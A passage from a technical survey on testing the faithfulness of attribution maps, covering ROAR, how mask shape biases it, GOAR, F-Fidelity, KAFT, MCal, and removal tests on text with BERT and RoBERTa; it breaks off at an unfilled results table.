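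It is hard to predict from the dataset or the methods whether the two orders will agree. Without retraining, testing the second order takes little extra time, and libraries already support it. The pytorch-grad-cam version of Leemann's code includes a combined score, which is half the difference between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first results. Blücher and colleagues call the full difference the symmetric relevance gain. A combined score can hide a disagreement like the one on ViT-B/16, so testers should also report the two scores separately.

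## Controlling for the shape of the mask

Song and colleagues ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with two random controls. One deleted scattered pixels, and the other deleted a single random rectangle with the same area. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks, in per cent:

| Removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
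| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

A rectangle covering 30% of each photograph did more damage than deleting 90% of the pixels at random. This difference comes from the shape of the holes. Neither control uses the network or the class, so faithfulness and class leakage can't explain it.

The shape of the mask matters because a network can fill in scattered holes from the pixels around them. After random deletion of 90% of the pixels, any given 5 × 5 square has a $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%, chance of keeping at least one pixel, so a retrained network can still make out the object. A centred square hole covering 90% of a 224 × 224 image is about 212 pixels wide. It leaves a frame about six pixels wide, and the centre of the hole is more than 100 pixels from the nearest surviving pixel.

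### What processing a map cannot add

A method with compact maps might therefore do well on ROAR without being faithful. To test this on real attributions, Song and colleagues needed to change the shape of a map without making it more informative about the network. They used the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing data can't add information about its source unless the processing has some other access to that source.

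Let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method, $X$ for the image and $A$ for the attribution map. Let $\tilde A$ be a processed version of the map, computed from $A$ alone. Then

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \;\le\; I(Z;A \mid X)$$

The information is conditional on $X$ because the map depends on the image as well as on the network. The inequality follows from counting the information in both maps in two ways:

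$$I(Z;A \mid X) + \underbrace{I(Z;\tilde A \mid A, X)}_{=\,0} \;=\; I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) + \underbrace{I(Z;A \mid \tilde A, X)}_{\ge\, 0}$$

The second term is zero because anyone who has the original map can compute the processed one.

The ROAR score depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered image. The inequality does not limit how this amount changes, so processing can improve the score.

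Song and colleagues prove this with an example. An input has two features, each an independent fair coin flip, and the label equals the first feature. $Z$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The attribution scores the features (2, 1) when $Z = 1$ and (1, 2) when $Z = 2$, so it reveals $Z$ completely. ROAR then removes the higher-scoring feature. When $Z = 1$, this removes the first feature, so a new network can predict the label no better than chance. When $Z = 2$, the first feature stays, so the new network can always predict the label correctly.

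The processing step gives the first feature the sum of the two scores and the second feature the same sum minus a small number. The sum is always 3, so the first feature now ranks first whatever $Z$ is.

| | Original map | Processed map |
|---|---|---|
| Information about $Z$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the label after removal | 0.34 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible accuracy after removal | 75% | 50% |

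The ROAR score improves while the map loses everything it revealed about $Z$.

Whether the processed map is worse depends on what $Z$ represents. If $Z$ is the feature that the network uses, the original map is always right and the processed one is wrong half of the time. Suppose instead that the network always uses the first feature, and $Z$ is the choice between a good attribution method and a bad one. Then the original map is right only half of the time and the processed one is always right, even though we can no longer tell from it which method was used.

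### Blurring real attribution maps

For the experiments, Song and colleagues used two simple filters. One was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. The other was max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in the 3 × 3 square around it. They tested nine maps, including some controls, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With three removal ratios (10%, 30% and 50%), this makes 81 comparisons per filter, each based on averages of five runs. The table shows how often the filter improved the score:

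| Test | Gaussian blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, and some of the differences are small. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all three ratios use the same maps. But the pattern is too consistent to be chance. The effect was largest on CUB-200. The main exception was squared Grad-CAM, whose results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth. The improvement also appears in ROAD, whose fill is meant to hide the holes, so class information leaking through the mask is unlikely to be the main cause.

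### Blurred maps are not necessarily worse

The inequality doesn't show that blurring makes a map less faithful, or that ROAR rewards maps for being less faithful. Song and colleagues describe the processed maps as carrying less information about the network, but their theorem shows only that processing doesn't add information. A Gaussian blur this small is reversible in exact arithmetic, so the blurred map contains just as much information as the original.

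Processing can also make a ranking more accurate by combining information already in neighbouring scores. Suppose the true importance of every pixel on a boxer's head is 1 and that of every background pixel is 0, but the attribution adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each score. A head pixel then outranks a background pixel 64% of the time. Replacing each score with the average of nine neighbouring scores from the same region raises this to 86%.

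This works only if neighbouring pixels have similar importance. If the network relied on a few isolated pixels, blurring would spread their scores over pixels that don't matter.

Tests that don't remove any inputs give some evidence that blurring attributions helps. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. Integrated Gradients did poorly because it placed positive scores outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. After its attributions were heavily blurred, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a 448 × 448 image, it did better than Grad-CAM on VGG11, an image classifier.

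Rao and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which the other photographs can't influence the class score. In that version, the unblurred maps were nearly perfect, and blurring made them slightly worse by spreading scores across the borders. Blurring also didn't improve maps of the gradient multiplied by the input on networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that recentres activations. They suggest this layer effectively randomises the signs of the scores.

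So blurring can help find the right quarter of an image, at least for some methods and networks. But this test is coarse, and its blur was far stronger than the one in the ROAR experiments, so it can't show whether a one-pixel blur makes the ranking of individual pixels more faithful. The ROAR experiments do show that a better score is not evidence of more information about the network.

### Measuring how broken up a mask is

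Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a mask $M$ with 1 for a deleted pixel and 0 for a kept one, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M) = \sum_{i,j} |M_{i+1,j} - M_{i,j}| + |M_{i,j+1} - M_{i,j}|$$

The total variation of a mask counts the places where a deleted pixel touches a kept one, so it measures the total length of the holes' edges. A 224 × 224 image has about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels. Deleting half of the pixels at random gives a total variation of about 50,000, while deleting a square of the same area gives about 630.

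Song and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the retrained networks against the total variation of each method's masks, before any blurring. Methods whose masks had lower total variation led to lower accuracy, and so to better ROAR scores. A straight line fitted the points well for every dataset and removal ratio. $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, ranged from 0.83 to 0.96.

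This correlation can't show that smoothness causes the better scores, because the methods with smooth maps might also be more faithful. The random rectangle is better evidence of a causal effect, since it changes the mask's shape without using the network. Still, when one number computed without the network predicts most of a benchmark's results, the benchmark's ranking is weak evidence about faithfulness.

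### VarGrad and the scattered gradients again

Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared "appear to remove whole objects", while the other methods delete pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason for future work. The shape of the mask is a possible explanation, although their experiments didn't test it. A compact hole leaves a retrained network little to interpolate from, which would help VarGrad when the top-ranked pixels are removed. When only those pixels are kept, the scattered methods preserve a sparse copy of the whole photograph, while VarGrad preserves a patch.

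A rough comparison suggests how much of VarGrad's lead could be due to the shape of the mask. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy after deleting the same number of randomly scattered pixels. The rectangle results are for CUB-200, and the VarGrad results are from Hooker and colleagues' tests on Birdsnap, the other bird dataset.

| Removed | Random rectangle | VarGrad on the gradient | VarGrad on guided backpropagation |
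|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 69% | 64% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 32% |
| 70% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% | 14% |

At 90% removal, where VarGrad's results looked most impressive, a random rectangle does more damage than either version of VarGrad. At 10%, both versions do clearly more damage than the rectangle, which is better evidence that they find useful pixels. The datasets and training differ, so only large gaps are informative. A single rectangle is also more compact than a VarGrad mask, so shape alone should contribute less to VarGrad's damage than to the rectangle's.

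Shape has the opposite effect when a tester keeps the top pixels. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) compared maps from five depths of a network on ImageNet, and gave each depth its own random control. Its method, SMOE Scale, scores each position by how strong and how varied the network's activations are there. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after keeping the top tenth of the pixels and retraining:

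| | Finest maps | Coarsest maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.42 | 42.98 |
| SMOE Scale | 56.61 | 63.00 |

The coarse SMOE Scale map scores 63.00%, which looks worse than the 66.42% for fine random pixels, but it is 20 points better than a random map of the same coarseness.

On ImageNet, keeping the top tenth of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared did no better than keeping a random tenth. However, the random pixels were scattered, and a random map made of patches would probably have scored much lower. Correcting for shape therefore makes the method's keep score more impressive, though it also makes its removal score less so.

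The shape of the mask can't explain why a compact map does well on both tests. In the same 2019 paper, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did far better than the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation on the removal test, and at least as well as them on the keeping test.

### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park and colleagues proposed Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR), a test that uses no mask. Junghoon Seo worked on both this test and the blurring experiments.

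One objection is that pixel removal is all or nothing. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One attribution scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), matching the differences, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only after both are removed, and the two attributions get the same result. The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the image. If we rotated the axes so that the whole difference lay along one of them, removing that coordinate would be enough to lower accuracy.

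GOAR treats the attribution as a direction and moves the image along it:

1. Subtract the attribution $v$ from the image $x$, at several strengths.
2. Add a little noise to the result and let a diffusion model remove it, which pulls the image back towards natural ones.
3. Train a new network on the shifted images.
4. Count the test images that the new networks have misclassified at this strength or any earlier one. The count is cumulative because a large shift can carry an image past the other class, where a network can recognise it again.

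Step 2 prevents a new kind of leak, in which the new network learns to recognise the pattern left by the subtraction. Without this step, the attribution methods again did worse than a random vector. With it, GOAR separated the methods on three image datasets and three small tabular datasets, and the gradient and SmoothGrad came out best, which is almost the reverse of the ROAR results.

To check the test against a known answer, Park and colleagues created two classes with 64 features each. The features average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. They mixed the correct gradient with increasing amounts of random noise. GOAR's score got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR's and ROAD's didn't change.

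Park and colleagues count this as a failure of pixel removal, but all 64 features are equally important here, so a test of rankings should give every order the same score. The features are also highly redundant. A single feature identifies the class about 97% of the time, so accuracy hardly falls until almost all of them are removed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that pixel removal is acceptable for ranking individual pixels, which is what most people use a heatmap for.

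A second check used OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes its correct answers from simple models such as logistic regression. On a table of income data, the damage each attribution method did correlated with its overlap with the correct top features at +0.97 under GOAR and −0.75 under ROAR. GOAR did better, but the comparison may favour it. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the logit equals the model's weights, so if the weights are the correct answer, the gradient is correct by definition. Integrated Gradients measures contributions instead. GOAR and OpenXAI may agree because both favour methods that measure a direction, as the gradient does, over methods that measure contributions.

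GOAR may also be biased towards certain map textures. A diffusion model removes fine speckle more easily than broad patterns, and Park and colleagues warn that it may struggle with smooth distortions. Blurring the maps and rerunning GOAR would show whether this affects the scores. GOAR also requires a diffusion model for the data in addition to retraining, although the projection step took only three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10.

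### Random controls with the same shape

Testers who still want to use pixel deletion can control for the mask's shape directly. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation or similar measurements alongside ROAR scores, and not ranking methods by ROAR alone. Plotting accuracy against total variation shows whether a method does better than expected from its smoothness.

A random control with the same shape is a more direct check. One way to make it is to blur random noise and delete the image pixels where the blurred noise is highest, adjusting the blur until the mask has the same total variation as the attribution's mask at the same removal ratio. The control then removes blobs of roughly the same size as the attribution's, in places unrelated to the evidence.

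Masks with the same total variation can still differ in shape. For example, 78 squares of 8 × 8 pixels and six strips of 4 × 208 pixels have the same area and almost the same total variation, about 2,500. But the middle of a square is twice as far from the nearest surviving pixel as the middle of a strip, so it is harder to fill in.

Brocki and Chung borrowed the attribution's mask from another image, which matches the shape exactly. In a retraining test, the tester should choose that image without regard to class, or the mask could leak the class. The tester should also shift or flip the mask, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and the mask may otherwise still cover the object.

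A simpler but partial solution is to delete fixed patches for every method. This prevents single-pixel holes, but one method's patches can still form a solid block while another's are scattered. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, deleted patches for every method and for the random control, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they removed patches by blocking attention to them, all six class-specific methods beat the control, with areas under the deletion curve between 0.336 and 0.447, compared with 0.512 for the control.

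Each method needs its own control because the methods' masks differ in shape. For ROAR this nearly doubles the number of networks to train, but on a fixed model it adds only minutes. The tester should compare how much more each method lowers accuracy than its own control does. If a compact map and a scattered one both lower accuracy by ten points more than their controls, the compact map's lower accuracy after removal is no reason to prefer it.

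## Adapting the model without full retraining

A fixed model may react unpredictably to missing pixels, while a retrained model may use different evidence from the original. As a compromise, several researchers have tried adapting the original model to missing features while changing it as little as possible.

With a random 90% of the pixels deleted from ImageNet images, Hooker and colleagues' fixed ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.5%, and their retrained ones reached about 63.5%. When Cai and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, accuracy was 12.98% at the same level of deletion. These results suggest that most of the recovery requires changing the earlier layers, and those changes are also the most likely to alter what the network relies on.

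The methods differ in how much they change and in whether the attribution chooses the masks used for training:

| Method | What training changes | Does the attribution choose the masks? |
|---|---|---|
| MCal | a linear correction of the outputs | no |
| KAFT-C | the last layer | yes |
| F-Fidelity, IDSDS | all layers, starting from the original weights | no |
| KAFT | all layers, starting from the original weights | yes |
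| Training with masked inputs | all layers, while the model learns its task | no |
| EVAL-X | a separate model | no |
| ROAR | a new model for every attribution method and removal ratio | yes |

If the attribution method chooses the masks used to adapt the model, the model can learn to predict the class from which inputs are masked. Each attribution method also needs its own adapted model, so the tester can't compare the methods on the same model. Random masks avoid both problems. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) prove that such masks carry no information about the class. If the choice of mask $M$ doesn't depend on the class $C$, then $H(M \mid C) = H(M)$, so $I(C;M) = 0$.

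### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the original network on images with up to 10% of the pixels missing at random. They test every attribution method on this copy, and never delete more than 10% of an image during the test. For the $s$ top-ranked pixels out of $n$, they delete a random selection of

$$m = \min\left(\frac{s}{2},\ \frac{n}{10}\right)$$

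pixels, record the drop in accuracy, and average over 50 random selections. A large drop is good. They also delete pixels from the lower-ranked part of the image in the same way, where a small drop is good.

The curve can also indicate how many pixels matter. Suppose 100 pixels out of 1,000 are important and the attribution ranks them all first:

| $s$ | Pixels deleted | Important pixels among them, on average |
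|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 100 | 25 |

The score rises until $s$ reaches 100, stays flat until 200 and then falls. If 300 pixels were important, the flat stretch would run from 200 to 300 instead. A tester therefore has to vary the 10% limit to see which end of the flat stretch marks the number of important pixels. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern on images of coloured digits, and note that the bends are less sharp on real data.

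The 10% limit controls how many pixels are deleted but not how closely they cluster. If half of the pixels in Grad-CAM's top patch are missing, a 5 × 5 square inside it loses about 12 or 13. Deleting 10% of pixels at random removes 13 or more from a given 5 × 5 square less than one time in a million, so fine-tuning gives the copy almost no exposure to holes like Grad-CAM's.

Hesse and colleagues match the training and test images exactly, but their test is coarser. They fine-tune the model on images, half of which have one random patch set to zero. They then delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the class logit. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. Signed attributions often scored better than their absolute values, the opposite of what ROAR results suggest. Because the test deletes only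 one patch at a time, it can miss redundant evidence. If the boxer's collar and muzzle lie in different patches and either is enough for the network, deleting one barely changes the logit, so both look unimportant.

Fine-tuning on random masks saves more time when more attribution methods are compared, because they all share one fine-tuned model. Zheng and colleagues measured 2,925 seconds for fine-tuning, about as long as one ROAR retraining. Evaluating Grad-CAM alone took 3,466 seconds in total with F-Fidelity and 3,672 with ROAR. With a second method, the totals rose to 4,026 seconds for F-Fidelity and 7,378 for ROAR. At the same rates, ten methods would take about 8,400 and 36,900 seconds. These figures count one ROAR retraining per method, but a full ROAR test needs one for every removal ratio, so F-Fidelity would then save a lot of time even with a single method.

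### Ranking attributions of known quality

To check their test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution, producing six versions in a known order of quality. A good test should rank the noisiest version last. The table gives the rank correlation between the known order and the order each test produces when top-ranked features are deleted, with signs set so that 1 means perfect agreement. "Partial removal" uses random selections, as F-Fidelity does, but on the original model.

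| Data, network and attribution | Fixed model | ROAR | Fixed model, partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activity sensors, convolutional network, Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
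| Sentiment of sentences, transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | not run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other tests in every row, but much of the improvement came from partial removal, which needs no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped most with Grad-CAM and its relative LayerCAM on CIFAR-100. Even there the results are weak, because with six versions a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. All four tests recovered the order almost perfectly on images when they deleted low-ranked pixels instead.

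The negative correlations mean that adding noise to the map improved its score. This makes sense on a fixed model, because noise scatters the deleted pixels and scattered holes are especially disruptive. Fine-tuning removes most of that disruption. Deleting a random 10% of the pixels lowered the original CIFAR-100 ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, but the fine-tuned copy still reached 73.0%.

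Adding noise to a map makes it less faithful but also more scattered, and the fine-tuned copy has learned to handle scattered holes. A test that simply favoured compact maps could therefore pass this check by ranking the six versions correctly. Adding noise as smooth as the original map would separate the two effects.

Some models hardly need adapting. The accuracy of a recurrent network that classifies sentence sentiment fell only from 82.5% to 79.8% when a random 10% of the words were missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring this drop first and using a simpler fixed-model test if it is small.

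### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Cai and colleagues use the attribution to choose the masks. Their keep and fine-tune (KAFT) method keeps the top-ranked pixels, as keep and retrain does, but starts from the original weights. KAFT-C trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the epochs (passes through the data), this is about 100 times faster than keep and retrain and needs a tenth as many attributions for training images.

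The removal counterpart, |RAFT-C|, deletes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, which avoids the sign issue, and again trains only the last layer. The summary score adds up the accuracy gap between the two tests at nine removal ratios, from 10% to 90%, and multiplies the sum by the step size of 0.1. These are the scores for two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T:

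| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected Gradients averages over many reference inputs, and smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise along the path. The smoothed version performs best on both networks, while the average gap for ordinary Integrated Gradients falls from about 24 points to less than four.

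Part of Smoothed Integrated Gradients' lead may come from the shape of its masks. A fully retrained network can make good use of scattered pixels, which helps scattered maps in the keep test. But frozen layers were trained on whole photographs, so they may extract more information from a compact patch than from isolated pixels. Smoother maps could then have an advantage in both tests. Blurring the ordinary Integrated Gradients maps and rerunning the tests would show how much this matters.

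Training only the last layer also doesn't rule out class leakage. If the frozen layers respond differently to differently shaped holes, the last layer can learn which responses go with which class.

### Why Integrated Gradients did badly on Swin-T

Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the gradients are nearly flat along most of the path from the reference input to the image, so evenly spaced points mostly miss the part where the output changes. As evidence, they note that Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which uses a single point. A tester could check this by adding points until the attributions sum to the change in output, as completeness requires.

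The other suggested cause is that interactions between features cancel out. Their example is

$$f(a,b) = (a-b)^2$$

at $a = b = 1$, with a reference input of $a = b = 0$. The gradient for $a$ is $2(a-b)$, which is zero all along the straight path because $a$ and $b$ stay equal. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although setting either one to zero alone would raise the output from 0 to 1.

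Cai and colleagues say that averaging over other paths reduces this problem and that smoothing does so implicitly, but neither helps in their example. Changing $a$ first and then $b$ gives scores of +1 and −1, and the opposite order gives −1 and +1, so both scores average to zero. If smoothing adds noise $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_b$ to a point on the path, the gradient for $a$ becomes $2(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_b)$, which also averages to zero. Any complete method that treats $a$ and $b$ alike must score both at zero, because the output is the same at both ends of the path. Cancellation of this kind can't explain why smoothing helped so much on Swin-T.

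### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

The smallest change leaves the whole network as it is. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, published in March 2026, correct only its logits $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

This method, called MCal, fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the intact input. With four classes, it learns only 20 numbers. Training takes seconds, and the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

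Suppose that blacking out patches of a brain scan always adds 3 to the logit for "healthy". A scan with logits of 5 for "tumour" and 3 for "healthy" then gets 5 and 6, so the prediction changes to "healthy". Subtracting 3 from the "healthy" logit restores the original prediction. But if the black patches make tumour scans and healthy scans produce the same logits, no correction to the logits can separate them.

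Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. They measured missingness bias as the change in how often the model predicts each class when features are missing. MCal often had less bias than a model fine-tuned on inputs with half of the features missing, though fine-tuning did better on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs.

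That comparison favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each removal ratio, while the fine-tuned model had to handle all ratios. Sridhar and colleagues report in their appendix that a single correction for all ratios usually does worse than fine-tuning. A model can also score well on the bias measure without being accurate. If half of the scans show tumours, a model that guesses by coin flip on altered scans has no bias. However, MCal also improved accuracy at every removal ratio.

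It is less clear how much MCal would change a removal test. If the correction only adds a constant to each logit, it shifts every attribution method's logit curve by the same amount at each removal ratio, so the methods stay in the same order. The order can change if the test tracks probability or accuracy, or if $W$ mixes the logits of different classes. Sridhar and colleagues tested whether calibration improves LIME and SHAP explanations, but not whether it makes a removal test rank attribution methods more accurately.

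### Training with masked inputs from the start

Developers can prepare a model for removal tests while they train it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this when training BERT, a pre-trained language model, to classify texts. For every example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

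They argue that an ordinary model's response to masked text depends on factors that an explanation shouldn't reflect. Suppose a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, yet the explanation is based on comparing the output for the original word with this one.

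Training with masked copies lowered accuracy on intact text by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. It improved accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word.

It also changed how explanation methods compared. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured how much confidence the model lost when it kept only the top-ranked words, so lower is better:

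| Method | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 33.98 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

Anchors and gradient search both look for a set of words that preserves the prediction. They did better than LIME when the model was trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because they could exploit the model's erratic responses to unfamiliar text. When training included masked copies, LIME came first and gradient search last.

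The two kinds of training may also produce models that use different evidence. A given word is missing from 79% of the masked copies on average, so training on them strongly favors learning every available clue. This is fine if people will use the resulting model, but its explanations don't apply to a model trained without masked copies.

EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator instead of trying to preserve the original model. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani and colleagues train this evaluator on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being missing, then check whether it can predict the label from the features that an explanation selects. This exposes explanations that encode the label in their choice of features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that selects a full stop for every positive prediction and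 a comma for every negative one. Training on random masks doesn't teach the evaluator to link full stops with positive labels. But EVAL-X would give the boxer's muzzle a good score as an explanation even if the original network used only the collar, and Hase and colleagues object to the method for this reason.

### Measuring how much the model has changed

A weaker form of the same objection applies to every method that adapts an existing model, since the adapted model is not the one people wanted to explain. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour, but point out that accuracy on intact images barely changed, rising from 76.12% to 76.92% for ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that the model's behaviour stayed the same, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different pixels.

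Agreement on individual images is more informative. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning with more missing pixels made the network more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions, so they prefer a moderate 10%. They also compared Grad-CAM maps from the two networks by eye and found them similar. A rank correlation between the maps would be better, especially alongside the same correlation for two networks trained from different random starts. If the adapted network differs from the original as much as an independently trained one does, we learn little about the original from the test.

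Planted cues would test the most worrying change directly. A tester could train a network that uses the collar and ignores the muzzle, adapt it, and check whether it has started to use the muzzle. The risk depends on the masks. Deleting a scattered 10% of the pixels almost never hides a whole collar. If the masks hide one of 16 patches in half of the images, and the collar fits inside a patch, about 3% of the images lose the collar, so learning to use the muzzle would reduce the training loss slightly. The reduction would be much larger with masks that hide most of the image.

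### Which method to use

Developers who can still train the model should consider training it on masked inputs too, because they can then test and explain the same model that they deploy. For an existing image model, fine-tuning on random masks is the best general choice when there are many attribution methods to compare. The fine-tuned model differs from the original, but this doesn't matter if people are willing to use it instead and the tester recomputes the attributions for it.

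KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| suit testers who want to keep the network's internal features fixed, but the low accuracy after random deletion shows that those features still respond badly to missing pixels. MCal is the only one of these methods that works when a tester has access to a model's logits but not its weights. Full retraining is still the right choice for finding out what information the data contain.

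However they adapt the model, testers should also run the removal test on the original model with partial removal, which takes little extra time. If the attribution methods rank in the same order in both tests, adapting the model probably didn't determine the ranking.

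## Removal tests on text and other non-image data

Testers can replace a deleted pixel with the average colour, but words have no average that could be used in the same way. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any token that replaces a deleted one either has its own meaning or is a symbol that the model may never have learned to ignore.

Cutting the token out causes other problems. Removing "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "film" makes the sentence ungrammatical and shifts every later word one position earlier.

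Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a token. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and measured the accuracy of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on sentence pairs (SNLI) and film-review sentences (SST-2).

| What happens to the token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A mask symbol replaces it | best or close to best |
| The model's attention skips it | best or close to best |
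| The tester cuts it out | up to 4.7 points below skipping it |
| Zeros replace its internal numbers | up to 10.5 points below the mask symbol |
| A second language model fills the gap, and the tester averages over the fills | often more than 10 points below the best |

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a measure of how familiar the altered text is to the model. That is reasonable for the first four rows, which add no new words. The last row is harder to interpret, because accuracy also falls if the second model replaces "great" with "terrible" in a review.

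The mask symbol works well for BERT and RoBERTa because they were originally trained to fill in masked words. Most large language models were trained to predict the next token instead. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) therefore proposes replacing important words with fluent generated text, though this brings back the risk of adding new evidence.

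Researchers haven't agreed on what should replace removed text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, an odd choice in the middle of a prompt because these tokens normally mark the end of a text. These differences mean that scores from the three papers aren't comparable.

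### Remove, retrain, recompute

Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to deal with redundant evidence. The test masks the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, trains a new model, recomputes the attribution from that model and then masks the next tenth. Earlier masks stay in place, and the rounds continue until the whole text is masked. The tester compares each new model's performance with that of a model trained on randomly masked text.

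Suppose every positive review reads "A superb cast tells a brilliant story" and every negative one reads "A dull cast tells a clumsy story". The original model looks only at the second word, so a faithful attribution ranks "superb" first and gives "brilliant" no credit. If the tester masks one word per round (shown as □), the two tests differ from the second round on:

| | Ordinary ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
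|---|---|---|
| One word masked | A □ cast tells a brilliant story | A □ cast tells a brilliant story |
| Two words masked | A □ □ tells a brilliant story | A □ cast tells a □ story |
| Accuracy of the new model | 100% | 50% |

After the first round, the new model has to use "brilliant", so its attribution ranks that word first. Ordinary ROAR keeps using the old ranking and may leave "brilliant" in place until the end.

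Recomputing the attributions helps only between rounds of masking, so it matters how many tokens each round masks. Madsen and colleagues masked a tenth of the tokens at a time because masking them singly would require training the model too many times, but they also tried masking just the first ten one by one. On bAbI-3, an artificial task that requires combining three sentences from a passage, masking ten tokens one by one in the order given by the gradient lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 30%. Masking about 30 tokens at once lowered it only to 65%.

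They summarise each curve in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens in the attribution's order, and $b(r)$ the same for random masking:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A method that does no better than random scores 0%. A method whose first step removes everything useful scores about 100%.

Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on eight datasets: two of film reviews, two of hospital records, SNLI and three bAbI tasks. They used RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and, in this version, has a layer of attention weights that can serve as an attribution. These are the scores, in per cent, for three of the datasets:

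| Method | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | IMDB reviews, LSTM | IMDB reviews, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
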